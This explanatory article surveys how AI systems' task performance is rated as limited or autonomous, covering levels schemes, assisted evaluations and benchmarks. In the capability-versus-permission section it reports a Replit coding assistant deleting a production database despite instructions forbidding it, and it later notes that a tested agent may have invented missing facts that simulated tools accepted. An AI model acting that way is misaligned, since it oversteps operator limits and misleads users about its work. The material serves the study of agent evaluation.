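# Limited and autonomous task performance: how AI systems are evaluated

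## What separates limited from autonomous performance of a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many kinds of professional work, from writing software to drafting contracts, but how much of each job they do varies widely. A system may do one part, such as a calculation or a paragraph, and leave the rest to a person, or it may take the job from the client's brief to a finished product that the client accepts. The difference matters to employers deciding how much checking to pay for and to economists studying which jobs AI could change. It also matters for safety. Several AI developers treat the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks alone as a threshold of higher risk, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang noted in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

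An AI system's performance is limited when it does only part of a task, or when a competent person must direct, correct or finish its work before anyone can use it. A system performs autonomously when it is given the brief a professional would get and delivers work that meets a stated standard, at a stated reliability, without human correction. Both terms apply to a particular kind of task, so the same system can be autonomous at one kind and limited at another.

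### Basic terms

A task is a unit of work with a definite starting point and a result that someone can judge. In *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built each task from a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a report or a 3D model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, adds that a task must not be easy to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

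An agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal, though not everyone uses the word this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A system that chooses its own steps but needs help partway through fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's, so readers can infer little from the word "agent" alone about how much help a system needs.

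The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it, returns the contents and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the work ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent tests the model and the scaffold together.

A human baseline is the time or quality that qualified people achieve on the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose any important differences in conditions. The meaning of "human level" also depends on which people are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends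 a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. METR contracts professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and the experts behind GDPval averaged 14 years.

Reliability is the share of a system's attempts at a given kind of task that succeed. Some researchers use the word only for consistency across repeated attempts.

### An example: the price quote

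*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a GDPval task in which a prospective client asks an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer for a quote. The manager has an Excel price list, must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and must return the quote as an Excel file. Suppose that the client wants forty patient monitors, that the price list gives a discount on large orders, and that only some of the listed models meet the standards.

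The manager might do nearly all of this alone and ask an AI system only for a spreadsheet formula that applies the discount. The manager still reads the request, picks the model, checks the standards, adds the delivery charge and sends the file. This is limited performance, however good the formula is, and it gives little evidence of what the system could have done, because the manager asked for nothing more.

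Now suppose the manager gives the same system the request and the price list and asks for the whole quote. The system returns a tidy spreadsheet that looks complete, but the manager finds that it prices a model that fails the standards and leaves out delivery. The manager corrects both mistakes and sends the quote. The system has worked on every part of the task and may have saved the manager time, but its performance is still limited because the client could not have relied on the quote without the corrections.

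Whether such drafts save time depends on the cost of checking them. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who obtains a draft, reviews it, and does the whole job unaided if the draft is not good enough. Let *M* be the time the system takes, *R* the time to review the draft, *H* the time to do the job unaided, and *w* the chance that the draft is good enough. The expected time is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

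which is shorter than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. For the GDPval tasks they put review at 109 minutes on average and the unaided work at 404. If the system's own running time is negligible, drafts must be good enough more than about 27% of the time before the arrangement saves any. The model is harsh in one respect, because a manager who can mend two cells does not start again from nothing. In another it is lenient, because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

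In the last version of the example, the system picks a compliant model, applies the discount, includes delivery and returns a quote that the manager sends unchanged. People usually mean this kind of result when they speak of autonomous work. However, one such quote is weak evidence of autonomous performance, because the next might contain an error. A manager who does not know how often errors occur will keep reading every quote before sending it. The definition of autonomous performance rules out correction, and a manager can safely stop checking only once there is evidence that corrections are rarely necessary.

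### What a claim of autonomy must state

"The AI prepared the quote" is true whether someone had to repair the draft or it went out unchanged. To tell these cases apart and predict how the system will do on the next quote, a reader needs to know what the system had to work with, what help people gave it, what standard the result met, and how often it met that standard.

A system's resources for a task include the brief, the files, the tools and the scaffold. If the brief names the right tab of the price list and describes the layout of the finished quote, whoever wrote it has already done some of the manager's thinking. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of such help by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse, mainly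 because it struggled to work out the missing context. Real work often starts without that context. Brand and Burnham observe that tests of this type give the system a single fixed prompt, whereas people go back and forth with a client to settle what the client wants.

Help covers anything a person does between the brief and the finished work, including answering a question, approving a login, pointing out an error or choosing the best of several drafts. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, argue that an evaluation should account for human labour as well as the quality of the result. Most of the data-science tests they surveyed looked either at assistants that follow a person's instructions or at agents that work entirely alone, and neglected the collaboration in between. Even a small amount of help can change a result. Feng and colleagues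 imagine one agent that earns money on its own and another that fails to only because it lacks a user's approval. A pass-or-fail test would give them opposite results, although one click would make them equivalent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) warns that computer logs can also miss human help, because a person may later review the output of an agent whose records show no human involvement.

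A quote can pass one standard and fail another. The standard might be that the client accepts it, that an expert judges it as good as a colleague's, or that its totals match an answer key. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's in a side-by-side comparison and asked other experts how bad it was. Their categories ran from "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, through "bad" to "acceptable but subpar". A quote in the last category would fail a test of parity with professionals, yet a busy manager might reasonably send it. The grader also has to check the right outcome. If a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, Anthropic's guide says to check whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also says that, for a well-specified task, two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. Experts would easily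 agree on a quote's arithmetic, but they might disagree about whether its covering note would reassure a nervous client.

A demonstration cannot show how often a system succeeds. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts. Over three independent attempts, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Either figure can be useful, depending on the task. The 42% figure applies when a manager has three clients waiting and needs all three quotes to be right. The 98% figure applies when the system makes three attempts at the same quote and someone can recognise the good one. If the manager has to choose it, the manager is helping the system with the task.

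An average success rate can also hide the pattern of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as several properties, including consistency, the ability to withstand small changes in conditions, and limits on the damage when something goes wrong. Its measure of outcome consistency takes the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. For example, one system might always price domestic orders correctly and always get export orders wrong, with exports making up a quarter of orders. Another might have a 75% chance of success on every order. Both succeed 75% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.25. A manager can hand the domestic orders to the first system and keep the exports, but would need to check every quote from the second.

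A usable claim about the quotes might therefore be that, given the client's email, the price list and web access, and with no human help, the system produced quotes that an experienced account manager sent unchanged for 90 of 100 requests. The numbers are invented, but someone else could check a claim in this form and see that it doesn't cover clients who telephone or requests that arrive without a price list.

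### Capability, permission and running time

Describing an AI system's performance of a task as limited or autonomous is a claim about its capability, meaning what it can do alone. People also use "autonomy" to mean how much freedom operators give a system or how long it runs without stopping, but neither is evidence of capability.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision, so a developer can keep the same model and tools and still choose whether the agent asks permission at every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses separate scales for what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do. It compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still seek approval. The agent's capability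 limits how much permission the company may grant, and the company chooses a level within that limit according to the risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats low autonomy in high-stakes work as often deliberate, because checkpoints keep a person accountable. If the equipment manufacturer requires a signature on every quote above a certain value, that is company policy, and its system may be as capable as one that sends quotes by itself.

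Conversely, a system may have broad permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A manufacturer could let a weak system send its outgoing mail, and clients would receive wrong quotes with no human involved. That system would have a lot of freedom but would not be capable of autonomous performance as defined above.

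Running time is easy to measure but can mislead. A system that loops for three hours over a missing exchange rate runs far longer than one that finishes a correct quote in four minutes. Anthropic measured how long each turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic calls this measure an "imperfect proxy for autonomy". Faster models shorten turns, harder assignments lengthen them, and under the default settings users must approve each action. The company took the smooth rise across model releases as a sign that its models could handle more freedom than users gave them. That is plausible, but the user base was also growing quickly and the mix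 of work was changing. Running time also differs from a time horizon, which measures the length of task a system can complete by the hours a human expert would need.

### A range with no agreed cut-off

"Limited" and "autonomous" are the two ends of a range. Many ordinary cases fall between the quote that needed two repairs and the one that needed none. The system might stop once to ask about the delivery date, or the manager might correct only the spelling of the client's name. Testini and colleagues put a system in this middle range if it works independently while a person watches the sequence of steps and can halt it. Published scales divide the range in different places and do not all measure the same thing. Some of the scales Lassiter and Bent collect rank the system's performance, and others rank the part played by the system or its user.

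There is no standard cut-off for how small a correction must be before it stops counting, or for how high a success rate must be. The right figure depends on how serious a failure would be and how easily someone would notice it. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) says that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. It adds that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. A firm that sends out dozens of small quotes a week might accept 95%, since it can fix a mistake with an apology and a revised file. The same firm might find 99% too low for a quote that binds it to a hospital contract.

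## How have levels of AI performance and autonomy been defined?

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests options, chooses one and waits for approval, or acts unless someone stops it in time. At the tenth level, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The levels describe who holds control, so a computer at the tenth level could still do the job badly.

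SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers, grades driving from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, with full automation. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) write that the levels differ in the limits on the environment, who is responsible for the driving, and the human's role as fallback. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but the person at the wheel must take over when it signals that it cannot continue. At Level 4 the car must bring itself to safety without human help.

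Levels 3 and 4 apply only within the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed the system. A taxi that drives at Level 4 in a sunny city may not drive itself in a snowstorm. A manufacturer could label an office system in the same way, stating that it prepares quotes on its own for domestic orders below a certain value and that an account manager finishes any quote the system cannot.

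### Performance and autonomy as separate scales

Researchers at Google DeepMind modeled their "Levels of AGI" on the SAE levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use one scale for how well a system performs and another for how people work with it.

| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
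|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI: a person does everything |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Tool: a person controls the task and automates routine parts of it |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Collaborator: person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals |
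| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Expert: the AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than every human | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous |

The performance and autonomy scales are correlated because more autonomous ways of working generally require more capable systems. But their levels do not match one to one, so a system with Expert performance need not work as a Collaborator.

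The levels from Competent up to Exceptional are defined by comparison with people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is Superhuman but narrow. A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots such as ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so classed them as "Emerging AGI".

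That placement was a judgement, because the scheme includes no test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert, which should mean better than 90% of people with the relevant skill. But they give it that rating because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which is a much lower standard. They add that it may be only Competent in ordinary use, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work.

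Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale because greater capability makes new ways of working possible but does not require anyone to adopt them. For example, a driving instructor or examiner may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. Their paper also lists different risks for different levels of autonomy, including loss of skill when AI is used as a tool and misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its users did not intend, when it is used as an agent.

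Describing autonomous performance requires both scales, because a performance level only sets a standard of quality and an autonomy level only describes how people and the AI system divide the work.

### The role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by what the user does. They illustrate all five with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

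At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a report. A collaborator (Level 2) divides the work with the agent and can edit its contributions or take over. With the user as consultant (Level 3), the agent plans and does most of the work but asks for advice, such as which literature deserves a closer look. The user can request changes but may have no way to make them directly. The agent contacts an approver (Level 4) only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get past or is about to take a consequential action. An observer (Level 5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise get involved.

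The two schemes are easy to confuse because they use the same terms differently. In the Google DeepMind scheme, "consultant" is Level 2 and refers to the AI. In the second scheme, it is Level 3 and refers to the user, and the AI does much more of the work. "Collaborator" is Level 3 in the Google DeepMind scheme and Level 2 in the second.

The top levels of the two scales also differ in substance. At Level 5 on the user-role scale, the user only watches. Feng and colleagues give the example of Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the video game Minecraft. Morris and colleagues, writing in 2023, described Level 5 on the Google DeepMind scale as not yet unlocked. They expect a fully autonomous AI to act as people intend without constant oversight and to know when to consult them. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question could therefore remain at Level 5 on the Google DeepMind scale,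 but not on the user-role scale.

An agent's level of autonomy can also change in use. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who lose interest will approve whatever appears on the screen. An agent designed for Level 4 would then work much like one at Level 5.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Developers write some of these choices into software, so Cihon and colleagues tried to score an agent's autonomy by reading its code without running it. They worked with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. One of its settings determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

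Their scheme rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern the agent's possible impact. These are the actions it can take, which range from conversation alone to running any code, and the environment it can reach, which ranges from a restricted one to both the internet and the user's own machine. The other three concern oversight and cover whether the agents in a system interact in a fixed sequence or without limit, how often they consult a person, and how easily someone can see what they are doing.

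Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight received the highest rating for actions, and seven received the highest rating for never consulting the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that the range of possible actions is hard to read from the code because developers add their own tools and other frameworks. The low figure for actions may also be partly statistical, since kappa tends to fall when most cases belong in one category.

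Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources, and the agent cannot do damage during the test because it never runs. However, the code may show that one agent consults the user without showing how much its subordinate agents do unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also could not settle whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture what passes between user and agent, and would rather run the agent and record how much help it needs. Code inspection also cannot show whether an agent will give a client the right quote, even when the settings show that it will never ask for help.

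### Asking experts to rate AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of school pupils, first had experts rate AI on questions from education tests and then extended the method to professional tasks. In July 2022 it asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could do 13 tasks from German and American tests that certify workers. The tasks came from six occupations and included giving a manicure, perming hair and building a 3D model with design software.

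According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%, depending on the task. The OECD counted it as agreement when at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer. By that generous rule, they agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and they split on the other four. Average confidence across all the tasks ranged from 30% for the most sceptical expert to 73% for the most optimistic.

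The experts found the exercise hard, largely because the task descriptions lacked detail. The design task required a 3D model but did not specify whether the object was a cup or a car, and some experts searched the internet to learn what the jobs involved. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings. The manicure, which was described briefly, averaged 35%, compared with 19% for the hair treatment, which was described at length. The OECD could not tell whether the manicure was easier or its short description hid the difficulties. Some experts also pictured a general-purpose system, while others pictured a specialised machine that would cost far more than a human worker.

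In September 2022 the OECD tried again with nine of the tasks. Experts now rated the capabilities each task requires, chosen from a list of 18 by the consulting firm McKinsey. For each capability, they gave the level AI had reached and the level a human would need. This separated the parts of a task but raised new problems. The scale referred to quartiles that did not correspond to its "human-level" mark. Experts were unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only for the given task. They also asked whether a robot would work alone or as a person's assistant, which is the difference between autonomous and limited performance. Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are now more useful as evidence about the method than about AI.

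In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD measured AI against nine broad human abilities rather than individual tasks. It argued that the economy contains thousands of tasks, most of which draw on several abilities that AI may affect differently. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built a five-level scale for each ability, and 25 researchers reviewed the results. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 requires every aspect of the human ability. The group used formal tests and competitions where they existed. It relied more on expert judgement for abilities such as creativity and social interaction, which have few or no adequate tests.

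The OECD's published ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. They place AI at Level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They place it at Level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. To earn a level, a system must show most of that level's features consistently and reliably. Large language models only just reached Level 3 for language, because they reasoned poorly and hallucinated, stating false information as fact. No ability was rated 1, 4 or 5, partly because the OECD put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones.

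These ratings are now two years old. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said they needed revision for the systems of 2025 and that an update would follow in early 2026. In February 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) still used the ratings from late 2024, and no revised ratings appear to have followed. The same paper reports that AI systems had by then reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's capabilities in the nine domains with what occupations require, so any such estimate made with the 2024 ratings could understate how close AI has come to meeting a job's requirements.

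### ChatGPT on each scale

Ratings of ChatGPT differ widely between scales. Google DeepMind's performance scale placed it at Level 1 in September 2023. The same scheme's autonomy scale lists using a language model to summarise a set of documents as an example of Level 2, where the AI acts as a consultant. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed ChatGPT Canvas, a workspace for editing documents with the model, at Level 1, where the user acts as an operator. The OECD rated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in 2024, at Level 3 for language and Level 2 for social interaction.

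The older scales fit chatbots less well. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send or discard belongs in the lower half of Sheridan and Verplank's list, since the person still decides, and it has no SAE level. Cihon and colleagues did not score ChatGPT, but a chatbot limited to conversation would get their lowest rating for actions.

The ratings differ partly because OpenAI changed ChatGPT repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, but most of the spread would remain if everyone had rated the same version. The Google DeepMind performance scale compares the system with skilled people across many tasks, the OECD compares it with one human ability at a time, and Feng and colleagues consider only the user's role. The ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore compatible, and a statement such as "ChatGPT is at Level 2" is meaningful only if the scale is named.

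Two autonomy scales can rate the same simple program differently. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. They call it highly autonomous because no user takes part. Under the code-based scheme of Cihon and colleagues, the agent's autonomy would score high on human involvement, since it never consults anyone, but much lower on actions, since it can only calculate. Cihon and colleagues count the range of available tools as part of autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as a separate property, which they call agency.

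### Objections to levels, and a defence

Systems with the same rating can differ in ways that matter to anyone choosing between them. The OECD rated both GPT-4o and AIBO, a Sony social robot, at Level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and little social perception, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was worse at solving social problems.

The OECD's problem-solving scale has a similar difficulty. Language models could work on problems stated in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to Level 1. The overall rating of Level 2 came from a different type of software, which plans logistics or checks designs by formal rules. Applied to chatbots, Level 2 would understate their ability to work with everyday language and overstate the range of problems they could handle. Lassiter and Bent avoid some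 of this difficulty by treating autonomy as one of five separate dimensions of an agent, alongside its interaction with its environment, its learning, its pursuit of goals and its coherence over time.

The steps between levels are also unequal. If a skill follows a bell curve among skilled adults, the step from Competent to Expert covers about 1.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and the step from Expert to Exceptional about 1.0. The last step, to Superhuman, has no fixed size because it depends on how good the best person in the world is. The OECD criticises that top level as abstract and hard to measure.

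The OECD's steps also have no common unit. The knowledge scale places the end of hallucination at Level 5, while the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related ability, at Level 3. The OECD concedes that it may need to harmonise the two. The ratings therefore should not be averaged. The mean of the nine ratings for November 2024, 2.4, does not correspond to any amount of ability.

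Wide steps can also hide progress. Hobbs and colleagues used the indicators to describe four possible futures for 2030. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI closely resembles the systems of 2025, yet its nine ratings are identical to those for late 2024. Either the advances of 2025 were too small to change any rating, or the scales were too coarse to register them.

Defenders of levels can accept much of this, since levels are mainly meant to help people communicate. Morris and colleagues argue that the SAE levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in self-driving cars, and they use their own levels to clarify a dispute about AGI. Some researchers held that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, while OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place the first definition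 at Emerging and the second at roughly Exceptional, which shows that the two sides largely disagreed about what level of performance should count as AGI. The OECD makes a related case for basing its indicators on human abilities, which change slowly enough to serve as a fixed reference. Benchmarks, by contrast, go out of date quickly, and people outside the field cannot easily interpret their scores.

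This is a good reason to have levels, but it doesn't justify giving a system only one. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document the mixture of levels a model reaches. "Competent at short essays and Emerging at mathematics in September 2023" is more useful than "Emerging AGI" because it specifies the tasks and the date, so someone could check each rating.

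## How can a test show how much human help a system needs?

Most benchmarks give an AI system a task, leave it to work alone and record whether it succeeded. Suppose two systems are asked to prepare a set of price quotes, and each gets half of them wrong. One fails because nobody has told it where the monitors should be delivered, and a single answer would fix the problem. The other misreads the price list, leaves out the discount and needs a manager to correct its work at every stage. Both score 50%, although the first would save the manager far more time.

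Help can even reverse the ranking of two systems. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a simulated human partner. On 30 research tasks that end in a written proposal, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 20% of the time alone and GPT-4.1 13%. With a partner who answered questions and commented on drafts, DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 20% while GPT-4.1 rose to 67%. Both models are now old, and GPT-4.1 also played the partner and graded the results, which may have favoured it. Still, a test without help would not have shown how much more GPT-4.1 gained from it.

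### Assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an assisted evaluation, in which a user helps the agent when it asks. The test varies the amount of help to find the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen pass mark.

The evaluator first sets the pass mark. The agent then attempts the tasks with no help, and if it reaches the mark it is at Level 5, where the user only observes. If it falls short, the evaluator runs the tasks again with the help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action. If it fails again, the user also gives the advice and feedback typical of Level 3, and so on towards Level 1, where the user directs the work. The user records every piece of help, in an automatic log if the user is another AI model or in a diary if it is a person. Once the agent reaches the mark, the evaluator compares this record with the descriptions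 of the five levels and assigns the one that fits. This comparison is needed because a user who is supposed only to approve or reject actions may also give advice, such as "yes, but use the newer price list".

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives an agent 50 requests for quotes and sets the pass mark at 80%. Working alone, the agent produces 23 acceptable quotes, or 46%. In the second round, a manager gives approvals whenever the agent meets a blocker, and it produces 31, or 62%. In the third round, the manager also comments on the work in progress, for instance by pointing out that a chosen monitor fails the standards. The agent then produces 42 acceptable quotes, or 84%, which places it at Level 3, with the user as consultant. Its performance on these quotes is limited because it needed corrections to pass.

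The result depends on the pass mark as well as the agent. A mark of 60% would put the same agent at Level 4, and a mark of 90% would require at least one more round. Fifty requests is also a small sample. A score of 42 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 71% to 92%, so a new set of requests could easily produce a different level. The success rate in each round is more informative than the level alone.

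Placing an agent at Level 1 takes five full rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then trying less help if the agent passes and more if it fails. This shortcut assumes that extra help never makes results worse, which is not always true. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with a simulated partner in two arrangements. In one, the two worked as equals, and in the other, the partner volunteered information at a fixed point. The volunteered information helped the model solve 27 coding and research tasks it had failed, but made it fail 13 it had previously solved, because the information came too early or distracted the model.

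On average, GPT-4.1 still did better with help. Its success rate in coding was 39% alone, 52% in the equal partnership and 64% when its partner volunteered information. In research, the rates were 13%, 67% and 70%. With a pass mark of 60%, GPT-4.1 would need a partner that volunteers information for coding but not for research, so an assisted evaluation should assign a separate level for each kind of task.

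Help also comes in different kinds, which have no simple ranking. Wu and colleagues separated clarification, which supplies missing information, from feedback on drafts and from control over actions. When the user held facts that the agent lacked, the agent completed 48% of the tasks it had failed by itself if given clarification alone, and 33% if given control alone. When the work needed repeated checking, feedback recovered 31% of failed tasks and clarification only 14%. Offering all three at once worked best for only one of six types of problem. An assisted evaluation introduces approvals before advice, so an agent that lacks one delivery address could drop to Level 3 unless the evaluator counts the missing address as a blocker.

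Help can also come before the work starts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of an agent that designs tests for other AI systems, compares runs that start with no human direction, with a one-sentence statement of intent, or with a detailed specification and a hand-picked list of sources. In a fourth version, a person also reads the results of each round and writes what the agent should do next. If an evaluator improves the brief between rounds of an assisted evaluation, those improvements belong in the record too.

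### Rating the help in a single run

Another method is to run each task once with a user available and rate how much steering the agent needed. For *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) built workplace scenarios from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. A language model read the record of each run and rated the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5.

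| Rating | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent did not finish, or still failed after heavy steering |
| 2 | The agent completed little without substantial redirection |
| 3 | The agent finished part or most of the work, but only after several meaningful interventions |
| 4 | The agent finished with limited steering |
| 5 | The agent finished alone, apart from obtaining essential information that only the user had |

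For these runs, Somerstep and colleagues left one to three necessary facts out of each request. In one scenario, a recruiter wants to fill "that senior opening" and asks the agent to schedule interviews and contact the candidates. The request does not give the job title, the interview time or the name of the manager in charge, so even a good human assistant would have to ask for them.

The grader was therefore told not to penalise questions about essential information that the agent could not have known. It was told to lower the rating only when the user had to steer the agent, for example by correcting the order of the steps, redirecting it or making up for its confusion. If every question lowered the rating, an agent could score higher by guessing the interview time than by asking for it. An agent that asks one necessary question can thus score 5 on this scale, though not on the user-role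 scale. A separate rating measured how well the agent asked for the missing facts.

Somerstep and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on scenarios from nine occupations. When requests were complete and no user took part, it made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the expected sequence of steps and 3.7 for grounding, which measures whether the tools' output supported its statements. In about 3,200 runs where requests lacked some facts, it most often asked for some of the missing facts but not all, yet it often completed the workflow autonomously. Having a user take part improved its sequence of steps but made its tool calls less accurate and its statements less well grounded.

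The study suggests that the agent could infer enough of the missing information to proceed, though the agent may instead have invented it. The tools were simulations that checked whether each required value was present and of the right type, so they would accept an invented interview time. The autonomy rating concerns how the agent carried out the workflow, and an agent might score well even if it invited candidates at the wrong hour, so the result needs a separate check.

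The design may also explain why help had mixed effects. Kimi K2.5 played both the user and the agent, and the simulated user knew the expected sequence of steps but could not see the tool calls. The user could therefore direct the agent back to the correct step without noticing that a tool call contained a wrong date or account number.

### Autonomy as a limit on complexity

It is also possible to give no help and find out how complex a task can become before the agent fails too often. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy this way:

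Autonomy = max{*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Here *k* is the complexity of a task, SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and *H* is the success rate the user requires. If *H* is 80% and the agent reaches it on tasks of up to five steps but not on longer ones, its autonomy is 5.

To count the steps, Wang and colleagues start from a record of the agent's actions, such as clicks. They group the actions into small steps that each have a purpose, then group those into larger ones. When an agent formats slides, for example, a series of clicks becomes the step "switch between colour themes", which might be grouped with "adjust title fonts" under the larger step "edit layout and theme". The complexity of a piece of work is the number of smallest steps it contains, so editing the layout in this example has a complexity of 2. The researchers can therefore get tasks of many sizes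 from one long record.

This measure avoids two problems that Wang and colleagues see in the alternatives. Human working time depends on people's ability as well as the task's difficulty, and a raw count of actions depends on the agent's software. To check the measure, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity. The model judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%. Step counts thus put tasks in roughly the right order, but they leave out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the work.

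Wang and colleagues applied the definition to published records of agents working on benchmarks. Even in software engineering, where most agent development has taken place, success rates fell sharply as complexity rose. Agents were more autonomous at design tasks. In fields other than computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the records provide little evidence about longer work there. Agents did best at self-contained activities such as reasoning and producing output. They struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

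That last result shows a weakness in the formula, because success does not always fall steadily as tasks get longer. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of three-step tasks, 70% of four-step tasks and 82% of five-step tasks. With *H* at 80%, its autonomy is 5, even though it misses the threshold on four-step tasks. A lucky run on a few long tasks could also make the score too high, so the definition also requires statistical confidence in the success rate.

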